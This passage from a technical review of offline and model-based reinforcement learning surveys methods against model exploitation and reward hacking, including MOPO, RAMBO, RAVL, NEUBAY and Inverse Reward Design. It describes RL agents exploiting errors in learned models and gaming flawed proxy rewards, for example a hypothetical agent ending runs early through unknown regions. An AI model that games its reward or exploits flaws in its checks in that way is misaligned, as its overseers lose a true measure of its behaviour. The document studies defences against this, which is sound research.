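Kurutach and colleagues observed over-optimisation directly when they used one network instead of an ensemble. On a swimming robot, the return predicted by the model was still rising at the end of each round of policy training while the real return was falling. They also compared one network with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20, keeping the rest of the planner fixed. Real performance improved as the ensemble grew, most clearly on the harder tasks. However, they plotted predicted against real returns only for the single network, so the evidence that the ensemble narrowed the gap between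 the two is indirect.

How the planner combined the networks also mattered. Planning on the mean or median of five networks' predictions did not prevent exploitation, and performance on a running robot called the half-cheetah fell later in training. The mean of five predictions is itself a single model, with errors the policy can exploit. Switching networks only between imagined runs also allowed exploitation. Switching at every step was the most reliable method, because a trick that takes several steps then has to work under a changing sequence of networks.

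ME-TRPO can also correct its models because the agent keeps returning to the real environment. In one test, Kurutach and colleagues stopped each round of policy training according to the policy's real return. This perfect check did not give the best results, because the agent then explored too little to train good models. Final scores in this setting therefore depend on data quality as well as on protection against exploitation.

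### Penalties and forbidden regions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data and cannot discover its mistakes by acting. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore subtracts a pessimism penalty λ × u(s, a) from the reward. If u is a valid upper bound on the model's error, the chosen policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. As in Uehara and Sun's theorem, the chosen policy should then do at least about as well as the one that collected the data.

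In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated u with a heuristic. Each network in their ensemble predicts a range of next states, and u is the width of the widest range. This width can be small even when the networks' predictions are far apart. If one network predicts that a cube will be at 0 cm and another predicts 10 cm, each with an estimated error of 0.1 cm, the penalty reflects only the 0.1 cm, not the 10 cm between the predictions.

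The tests of MOPO used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO adds a penalty to an earlier algorithm, MBPO. Over 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5, and MOPO scored higher on 11 of them. Copying the recorded actions scored higher than MBPO on five datasets and higher than MOPO on two. MOPO failed badly on one of those two, which held data from a hopping robot, half of it from a fully trained policy. Copying scored 111.9 on it, MBPO 56.0 and MOPO 23.7.

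The penalty made the largest difference when the task required behaviour missing from the data. In one test, the data came from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO earned 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while MBPO earned 14. Model exploitation would produce such a low score, but so could other training failures, and the cause can't be determined from the final score alone.

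The algorithm in *MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and colleagues, instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A known pair follows the learned model, while an unknown pair sends the agent to a halt state, which has a low reward and which the agent can never leave. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the algorithm finds the largest distance between the next states that any two models in an ensemble predict, and treats the state-action pair as unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold. In the cube example, a disagreement of 10 cm would end the run if the threshold were 5 cm.

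A hard boundary can rule out good plans. Suppose a shortcut passes through one unfamiliar state, which carries a penalty of 3, then goes back to familiar states and earns a total of 20 before the penalty. A planner that subtracts the penalty values the shortcut at 17 and prefers it to a safe route worth 15. If the planner instead treats the unfamiliar state as a halt state, it values the shortcut at almost nothing and takes the safe route.

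*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the halt state has a reward of 0, whereas MOReL often adds a large negative reward. A reward of 0 deters the agent from halting only if continuing would bring a positive return. In a task with a reward of -1 per step, an agent could raise its return by heading for an unknown region to end the run early, which would be a new form of specification gaming.

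It is unclear how far MOReL's published results test this design. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the released code lacks the halt state described in the MOReL paper, uses a different penalty size and calculates the threshold differently.

### Training the model against the policy

RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, comes closer to worst-case planning and needs no estimate of uncertainty. Its training loop has five steps:

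1. Fit a transition model to the recorded data.
2. Starting from recorded states, run the current policy for a few steps in the model and store the imagined transitions.
3. Improve the policy using the recorded and imagined transitions.
4. Adjust the model so that the policy earns less in it, while keeping the recorded transitions probable.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 trains the model to assign lower probability to imagined transitions that lead to high returns. Where recorded data are plentiful, they keep the model's predictions from changing much, so most of the change affects unfamiliar states. If a policy gets high returns from an imagined grasp that never occurred in the data, this step should make the grasp fail more often in the model.

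The balance in step 4 depends on λ, the weight on lowering the policy's return. Qiao and colleagues point out that RAMBO uses a λ of only 0.0003, and they tested other values. On half-cheetah data, the value estimates looked much the same at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. The estimates fell to extremely negative numbers at 0.05, and training collapsed at 0.1. The opponent therefore had little visible effect on the estimates at RAMBO's published setting, which makes RAMBO's scores weak evidence for worst-case planning.

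Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, is pessimistic in a more controlled way. For each recorded transition, it samples states within a distance ξ of the real next state and finds the one with the lowest value. It then trains the model to predict a next state of about that value. A second component weights the recorded transitions so that the model still predicts the dynamics accurately. Training was stable with ξ set from 0.01 to 10, and a larger ξ gave lower value estimates.

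This is milder than planning for the worst model whose predictions differ from the fitted model's by an average distance of at most ξ, although the ROMI paper presents the two as equivalent. Suppose ξ is 1, the predicted next state is worth 0, and a region worth −10 begins 2 units away. No state within 1 unit is bad, so ROMI's target stays at 0. A model that only has to keep the average distance within 1 unit could move the agent 2 units half the time, for an expected value of −5.

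*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the opponent but changed the updates. Each policy update in its algorithm, ROMBRL, accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response. ROMBRL also adjusts λ during training to keep the model inside the uncertainty set. On one dataset from a walking robot, RAMBO-style alternating updates did worst. Anticipating the model's response with λ fixed did slightly better, and also anticipating changes in λ did much better.

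Chen and colleagues also report errors in the proof for the second, easier-to-compute version of Uehara and Sun's uncertainty set. Their replacement bound shrinks at best with the fourth root of the amount of data instead of the square root.

The table gives average scores from both teams, and higher scores are better. Qiao and colleagues ran the standard D4RL test and NeoRL, another benchmark of simulated robots. Chen and colleagues ran D4RL with noise and a simulation of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. CQL learns from the data without a transition model, and MOBILE is a more recent method that uses a pessimism penalty.

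| Method | D4RL | NeoRL | D4RL with noise | Tokamak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.1 | 51.8 | 60.7 | −68.3 |
| MOPO | 64.1 | 28.7 | – | – |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 | 70.7 | −155.5 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 | 55.8 | −167.6 |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 | – | – |
| ROMBRL | – | – | 77.7 | −47.1 |

Each team's method leads in that team's own tests. CQL beats RAMBO in three of the four columns, so planning against an adversarial model did not reliably beat using no model. Differences between implementations can also be larger than differences between methods. MOPO averages 64.1 here, on a newer version of the datasets, compared with 36.7 in its original paper. It now scores 84.5 on the hopping-robot data where it had failed.

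The noisy test measures whether a policy can cope with small random disturbances, not whether it resists exploitation, which involves large errors that training has steered the policy towards. At each step, Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the change in the robot's state. They report that, on nine of the datasets, RAMBO's average score fell by 20% with noise, from 82.7 to 66.0, and ROMBRL's did not fall. But the noise-free scores for RAMBO come from another team's runs. With noise, RAMBO scored 13.7 and 19.5 on two datasets from the walking robot and averaged 80 on the other seven. Unstable training could explain this pattern just as well as sensitivity to noise could.

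The three tasks in the tokamak test are to make plasma pressure, density and rotation follow target values. This test has a different weakness, because its "real" environment is itself an ensemble of neural networks, trained on data from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A policy that exploited an error in those networks would be scored as controlling the plasma well.

### Comparing predicted and real returns

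Final scores can improve for reasons unrelated to exploitation, such as more stable training. In experiments covered in the next section, several offline methods of this kind failed even with perfect dynamics, so a penalty that raises the score may be correcting a problem other than exploitation. Studies that compare predicted with real returns measure exploitation more directly.

The clearest of these experiments with an ensemble is in *Offline Robotic World Model* by Li, Krause and Hutter (2025). They trained a model with five output networks, each of which predicts the next observation of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The pessimism penalty is λ times the variance of the five predictions. They then trained policies with different values of λ and compared the reward in the model with the reward outside it.

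With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but did badly outside it, where the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. At λ = 1, the reward in the model rose steadily and agreed well with the reward outside it. The experiment changes only the penalty and measures reward both in the model and outside it, so it is good evidence that penalising disagreement reduced exploitation of the model here.

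It also shows that the useful range of penalties can be narrow. Penalties half as large and twice as large both failed. The researchers found the right value by testing policies outside the model, which a designer cannot do if the agent must work the first time.

Li and colleagues also found that disagreement among the five networks and prediction error both rose as the model predicted further ahead. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because both tend to grow with each additional step. A stricter test would be whether the networks disagree about the particular transitions that an unpenalised policy exploits. All five share the same recurrent network, so an error in it could affect them all.

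The team then trained a policy on about an hour of recordings (some 180,000 transitions) from a physical ANYmal D and ran it on the robot. They published a video but no scores. The recordings contained no falls or collisions, and the team reports in the appendix that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning. One reason is that the recordings lacked contact measurements, which are needed to calculate the reward. The team suggests adding data from a physics simulator, although the paper's aim was to do without one.

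The size of the gap also depends on how the planner searches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on 50 new runs through a simple maze. Both used the same kind of learned model and tried to end as close as possible to a goal. One planner followed the model's gradient, repeatedly changing its actions in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance. As planning went on, the predicted distance fell but the real distance did not, so the gap grew. The other planner sampled many action sequences and refined the best ones, and had almost no gap. The researchers suggest that following gradients leads more readily to states outside the training data. A small gap may therefore reflect a weaker or differently directed search instead of a better model.

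Agrawal and colleagues reduced the problem without a set of models. They made the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the recorded next state. This adversarial training makes the model smoother, whereas RAMBO's makes it more pessimistic. After the training, the gradient planner matched or beat the sampling planner on six simulated tasks and one dataset of recorded human movement, in about a tenth of the time. Retraining the model on the real outcomes of exploitative plans, which had helped Amigo and colleagues' humanoid robot, did not improve the gradient planner.

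### What simulated benchmarks leave untested

None of these experiments tests an ensemble whose models were all deliberately given the same error, and a final score does not show how many errors the models shared or whether the policy used them.

An average score also hides rare disasters. If a policy scores 100 in each of 99 runs and destroys the robot in the hundredth, its average is still 99 when the simulator scores the disaster as zero. Such a failure could do far more harm outside a simulator. Simulated benchmarks also let researchers try several penalties and keep the best one. A method that needs this tuning may do worse where each trial is expensive or dangerous.

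The benchmarks also hold the reward fixed. A policy that runs faster than the data-collecting policy scores higher because the designers asked for speed. Success on these tasks is therefore at most evidence about model exploitation, not reward hacking.

### Repairing the model from human judgements

Penalties and adversarial models steer the agent away from the learned models' errors without correcting them, which can also keep it from good behaviour that the data do not cover. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct the errors without new recordings. A person who could not show a robot how to do a task may still recognise at once that a box cannot teleport, so their method has a person judge which of two imagined transitions is more realistic.

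The question has to be about how realistic a run is, not how successful it is. If people are asked which of two runs through a maze is better, they might choose the one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

Each answer changes the transition model directly. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a transition. The model's predicted chance that a person will prefer transition A to transition B is

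1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

If ℓ is −3 for walking round a wall and −1 for passing through it, the predicted chance that a person will find walking round more realistic is 12%. If the person does choose walking round, training makes it more probable and passing through less probable.

This is an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. In small puzzle environments, a model needed about a million answers to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW instead starts with a trained ensemble and asks about the states where its members disagree most. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about randomly chosen states. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW's questions improved the trained model, while questions about randomly chosen states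 made it worse.

A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all the answers, so the experiments do not show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, not the real return of a planner that used the repaired model. In the 10-by-10 mazes, 2.8% of transitions were still wrong, and a planner can exploit even a single false gap in a wall. Choosing questions by disagreement also directs no extra questions at errors that the models share.

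## Experiments that test whether model error and worst-case planning are what matter

Most designers of offline methods present their penalties as a defence against model exploitation. If the penalties do nothing else, a planner should do at least as well with a perfect model as with an imperfect one, because a perfect model has no errors to exploit.

### Replacing the learned model with the true one

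Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on nine D4RL datasets. In the training procedure that MOPO and its successors share, they replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and kept everything else the same. These methods base their penalties on the model's uncertainty, which is zero for the true dynamics, so the penalties vanish and the methods become identical. One set of runs therefore represents all of them.

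In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from the training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
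| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty methods scored below 20 on five of the nine datasets, and their average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Their half-cheetah scores mostly held up.

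The swap removes the model's errors and also switches off the penalty. It therefore shows that the penalty was needed for a reason other than errors in the model, not that accurate models are harmful in themselves.

### How short rollouts inflate value estimates

The cause is a shortcut that these methods take to limit model error. They do not simulate whole episodes, which last up to 1,000 steps in these tasks. Each simulated run, or rollout, starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps, often between one and five. To account for everything that would happen later, the algorithm learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For every simulated step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves

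Q(s, a) towards r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the policy's action in s′. The update corrects the value at s and takes the value at s′ on trust.

This works if the agent also acts from s′ at some point, because another update then corrects the value there. But suppose that rollouts last five steps and that some state is five steps away from the nearest recorded one. The agent can arrive there only as the rollout ends, whatever its policy, so it never acts from that state and no update ever corrects its value. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. They trigger a runaway process:

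1. The network's guess at the value of some edge-of-reach state happens to be too high.
2. Updates pass the error back along the rollout. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 at the edge adds 95 to the value five steps earlier.
3. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimated values, and so towards the most overrated edge-of-reach states.
4. A neural network tends to give similar states similar values, so raising the values near the edge also raises the value at the edge, and the process repeats from step 2.

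If the network always rates the edge state 2% above the state one step before it, each round multiplies the value by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. Even without rewards, a value of 100 would pass 10 billion after about 1,900 rounds. An agent in the real environment would reach the overrated state, earn ordinary rewards there and lower its estimate.

Sims and colleagues tested the mechanism in a toy problem where an agent moves around a plane and the simulated dynamics are exact. Full episodes last 30 steps, but rollouts stop after ten. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the policy learned to aim for the edge of what rollouts could reach, and the final policy ignored the rewards. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. This is strong evidence because the intervention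 changed only the suspected cause.

### Inflated values without inflated rewards

The evidence from real benchmarks is less direct, because no one can supply correct values for them. When Sims and colleagues trained on the walker's medium-expert data with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a return can be at most 100 times the largest reward, so values of that size would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step.

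The rewards the agent collected in the model were tiny by comparison, and no higher than under the true dynamics. They averaged 4.89 on one half-cheetah dataset, against 5.01 under the true dynamics, and 2.37 against 2.44 on a hopper dataset. On the walker's medium-expert data, both averages were 3.96. A policy that earns about 4 per step has a return of about 400, even inside the learned model. This failure is therefore not model exploitation as defined earlier, because the policy does not do well in the model either, and only the value function's estimate of its return is high.

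The comparison covers three datasets and does not rule out some contribution from model error. If the model falsely predicted a transition into a state with an inflated value, the immediate reward would still look normal. The runs with the true dynamics show that training can collapse without such transitions, but they could still contribute when the model is learned. Sims and colleagues note that the models on these benchmarks are already very accurate, and that errors in the dynamics are a separate problem that could matter more elsewhere.

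### Pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) keeps the short rollouts but trains several value functions, ten on all but one dataset, and updates them using the lowest of their estimates for the next state. For states within reach, the estimates mostly agree, so taking the lowest changes the update little. For states at the edge of reach, where nothing corrects the estimates, they differ widely and the lowest is far below the average. An extra training term keeps the value functions from becoming too similar.

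With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets. With learned models and no penalty for model uncertainty, it averaged 77.3 over twelve datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 70.3 for MOPO and 67.7 for RAMBO. So most of what the penalties achieve on this benchmark can be achieved without them.

RAVL still takes the worst case, but over a set of value functions instead of transition models. The results are therefore evidence against one explanation of why pessimism works, not against pessimism in general.

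Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties work mainly by accident, because states far from the data tend to be both hard to predict and hard to reach. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions. Even at the highest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so MOPO's penalty may well help in other ways too. When the agent saw only images, RAVL itself did better with a penalty on model uncertainty.

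In the previous section's benchmarks, MOPO's penalty may therefore have produced its large lead on the four-legged robot by preventing runaway values as well as, or instead of, model exploitation. RAMBO has no explicit penalty that vanishes when the model is perfect, so the swap does not test it directly. But it also relies on short rollouts, so the same doubt applies to its scores.

### Planners that simulate whole episodes

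The edge-of-reach problem does not arise when a rollout continues to the end of the episode, because there are no later rewards to estimate. The proofs about worst-case planning concern returns over the full horizon, so Sims and colleagues' results do not contradict them. The results show that the proofs do not extend to algorithms that stop after five steps. They also do not account for the direct measurements of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber, for example, counted the steps that their agent survived in the learned game and in the real one, without using value estimates.

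Simulating whole episodes is difficult because errors in the dynamics model accumulate over long rollouts. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes how shortening the rollouts trades these errors for errors in the value function, which accumulate because each value estimate builds on another. Covering 1,000 steps takes 200 chained value estimates with five-step rollouts, but only four with 250-step rollouts.

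Dropping the later rewards altogether can make a worse policy look best. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a greedy action yields steady rewards and then a large penalty just beyond the planner's horizon. If the action yields 1 per step for 11 steps and then a penalty of 100, a planner that counts only ten steps calculates a total reward of 10 instead of -89. A penalty for model uncertainty would not help, because the planner's model of those ten steps could be perfect.

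*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that can simulate full episodes. Most models predict one step ahead and use each prediction as the input for the next. ADM-v2 can predict several steps ahead from one state and a sequence of actions, so it builds on its own predictions less often. It also predicts the same state from several starting points, and Lin and colleagues penalise disagreement between those predictions. They report the best results to date on D4RL and NeoRL, while other models did worse with full-length rollouts.

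Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that ADM-v2's long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong, and that very long rollouts can lower its performance when the penalty is light. Full-length rollouts have no edge-of-reach states, so the penalty must help there for another reason. Most likely it keeps the policy away from model errors, as originally proposed.

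### Averaging over models instead of taking the worst

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, drops the penalty and uses Bayesian average planning. It trains 128 networks on the recorded data, keeps the 100 most accurate, and treats each as equally likely to be the true environment. The policy maximises average return across all 100. The policy also has a memory, because what the agent has seen in an episode is evidence about which network is closest to the true environment.

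A two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles, shows how averaging over models can help. Arm 0 pays 1 half the time. The data contain 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1, so the reward models disagree roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent pulls arm 0 for ever. A worst-case planner would do the same if its set included a model in which arm 1 rarely pays. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 a few times and then settles on whichever arm seems better.

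Suppose the agent spends ten of its 100 pulls trying arm 1. If arm 1 gives a reward only 1% of the time, the agent loses about 5 in expected reward. If arm 1 gives a reward 99% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains about 49. Ni and colleagues tested five reward rates and found this pattern of small losses when the unseen arm was worse and large gains when it was much better. The example suits averaging well, because a bad pull loses at most one reward and the agent can always switch back.

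The two approaches also need different coverage from the data. Uehara and Sun's guarantee for worst-case planning depends on the highest ratio, among the candidate models, of error along a policy's path to error on the data. Suppose one candidate has a mean squared error of 0.01 on both the path and the data, while another fits the data perfectly but has an error of 0.25 along the path. The second candidate's ratio is infinite, so the guarantee gives no bound for that policy. Ni and colleagues average the errors across candidates before taking the ratio. If the first candidate has a probability of 99% and the second 1%, the ratio is 0.0124/0.0099, or about 1.25.

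Ni and colleagues' bound for averaging needs data that cover both the policy the planner chooses and the best policy. Worst-case planning was attractive partly because it did not need data covering the chosen policy. Averaging also gives up the guaranteed minimum return. Ni and colleagues prove that the averaging policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin in some problems, provided that the true model has some probability, but they do not show how common such problems are.

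### Long rollouts that stop where the models disagree

NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long rollouts to guard against runaway values. Discounting multiplies an error in the value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout by γᴴ before it reaches the estimate at the start. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of the error remains after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The rest of the starting estimate comes from rewards the model predicts, so longer rollouts make the planner rely more on the model and less on the value function.

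Two features make such long rollouts usable in NEUBAY. The first, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions on one half-cheetah dataset diverged after about ten steps. The second is a cut-off that stops a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

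NEUBAY's cut-off is weaker than MOReL's halt state because NEUBAY uses the value function to estimate the rest of the return, without subtracting a penalty. The estimated return from an uncertain region can therefore still be high.

Ni and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off made the agent perform worse, even though it keeps the agent closer to the data. When they lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5. Rollouts then lasted about one to ten steps, the agent scored 5 or less on 16 datasets across the benchmarks, and the value estimates were far above its real performance. This supports Sims and colleagues' explanation with a different algorithm and learned models, because performance collapsed even though shorter rollouts should have reduced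 the damage from model errors.

### Which data favour which approach

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score on seven, and its lead was statistically significant on three of those. In the table, a method counts among the best if its score is the highest or statistically indistinguishable from the highest.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
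|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The first row fits the bandit example. If the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it guarantees little, and trying something else risks little. If the data is narrow but comes from a reasonably good policy, staying close to it guarantees more, and the networks have too few examples to represent the alternatives well. NEUBAY did worst in mazes crossed by a simulated four-legged robot, where it averaged 28.9 and the best pessimistic method averaged 64.9. The gap was much smaller on the D4RL locomotion tasks, at 80.1 to 83.6.

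These experiments compare whole algorithms, which differ in much more than how they handle uncertainty. For a closer comparison, Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. With a weight of 1, the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward at a step where the networks disagree by an average amount.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
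| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Heavy penalties clearly lowered average scores, while light ones made almost no difference to the average on D4RL. Some individual scores changed a lot, in both directions. With a suitable penalty, the score on the hopper's medium data rose from 54.2 to 105.8. In the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, the lightest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The test also somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version, using scores from the real environment.

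### A set without its worst member

These results do not count against planning over a set of models. NEUBAY uses 100 networks, far more than the usual five to seven. Reducing the set to five lowered its D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 65.9, and average scores also fell on the other three benchmarks. Some of the loss may come from the cut-off, since five networks measure disagreement less reliably than 100, but the cut-off also depends on the set.

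The scores are only limited evidence against planning for the worst case, because Ni and colleagues tested penalties but not a version of NEUBAY that plans for the worst of its 100 networks. They also didn't test minimising the largest regret, which would also give the bandit agent a reason to try the unseen arm. NEUBAY itself is still somewhat pessimistic, because its value updates use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten. This is a standard precaution against overestimation, although Ni and colleagues found that this choice played a secondary role.

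The cut-off matters more for model exploitation. NEUBAY keeps one network for the whole rollout, as the Bayesian average requires, although Kurutach and colleagues had found that this leaves room for exploitation. The agent's memory could even help it recognise which network it is in. The cut-off limits exploitation by ending rollouts where the networks disagree, because errors there are likely to be specific to one network. It does not detect an error that all 100 networks share, since such an error causes no disagreement.

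The tests with and without a penalty compare final scores, so they show which version performs better but don't measure how much either exploits its models. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where it is acceptable for the agent to adapt as it acts, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

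## Experiments with hand-written proxy rewards

To test whether planning over a set of rewards prevents reward hacking, researchers write a true reward and a flawed proxy, train the agent on the proxy, and score it on the true reward. The agent also needs a set of plausible rewards to plan over, but its designer supplies only the proxy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the set from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward. It assumes that designers have a training environment in mind and tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about the true reward, but only for situations that occur in that environment.

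Rewards in this method are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that an agent optimising w̃ collects in the training environment. The probability of the candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The product w·φ̃ is the return that the agent's training behaviour would earn if w were the true reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability if the agent's behaviour earns a high return under w compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.

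The main example is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer wants it to be quick and to prefer dirt to grass, and has in mind a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot to penalise. No behaviour on the training map touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava do not change, whatever weight the written reward gives it.

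A robot can be uncertain about lava and still walk into it. Suppose that each dirt cell gives a reward of −1, that the direct route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, and that a detour crosses eight dirt cells. Three samples from the posterior put the reward for each lava cell at −10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises average return values the direct route at −4 and the detour at −8, and walks into the lava. Because averaging over rewards amounts to planning with a single mean reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst sample instead. Under that sample, the direct route is worth −24 and the detour is still worth −8, so the robot takes the detour.

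The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar cells had been gold worth 10 each, the detour would have reduced its total reward by 24. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

Two details of the worst-case calculation mattered a good deal in these experiments. Taking the worst sample separately at each step worked much better than taking one worst sample for the whole route, because a small collection of samples may not include one that is bad for every dangerous terrain at once. The step-by-step version is a rectangular set, and its extra caution helped here. The zero point of the rewards also mattered. If the features are scaled so that one action is worth 0 under every sample, the robot takes that action unless the alternative is worth more than 0 under every sample.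 The best zero point was the average feature totals from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that in training.

With these choices, the robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. It also passed a test of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but for lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. Because the readings had always matched in training, every way of dividing the weight between the sensors fitted the training behaviour equally well, and the robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

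In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and rewarded the labels, every method did worse. With several lava cells on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as the target.

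The designers in these experiments were simulated, so nobody tested whether real people make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The set of candidates also has to include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what the designer wanted.

### Four simulators and their flawed rewards

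Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method, ORPO, in larger simulators. Liu and colleagues later used the same simulators to test max-min planning. Both teams also ran a test on language models.

| Simulator | What the agent controls | True reward | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Self-driving cars merging among human drivers | Short commutes, gentle acceleration, distance between cars | Rewards speed instead of short commutes |
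| Pandemic | The level of lockdown | Few infections, low political cost, light and steady restrictions | Leaves out political cost |
| Glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Low health risk | Counts only the cost of treatment |
| Tomato | A robot in a small grid | Number of watered tomatoes | Adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered |

Each simulator comes with a reference policy. The one for the traffic simulator imitates a standard model of human driving, and the one for the glucose simulator imitates a clinically tuned insulin controller. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in all four simulators, the proxy correlated with the true reward as long as the agent followed the reference policy.

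The correlation broke down under optimisation. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, and compares ORPO's penalty on visited state-action pairs with the usual KL penalty on actions.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
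| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, ORPO | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

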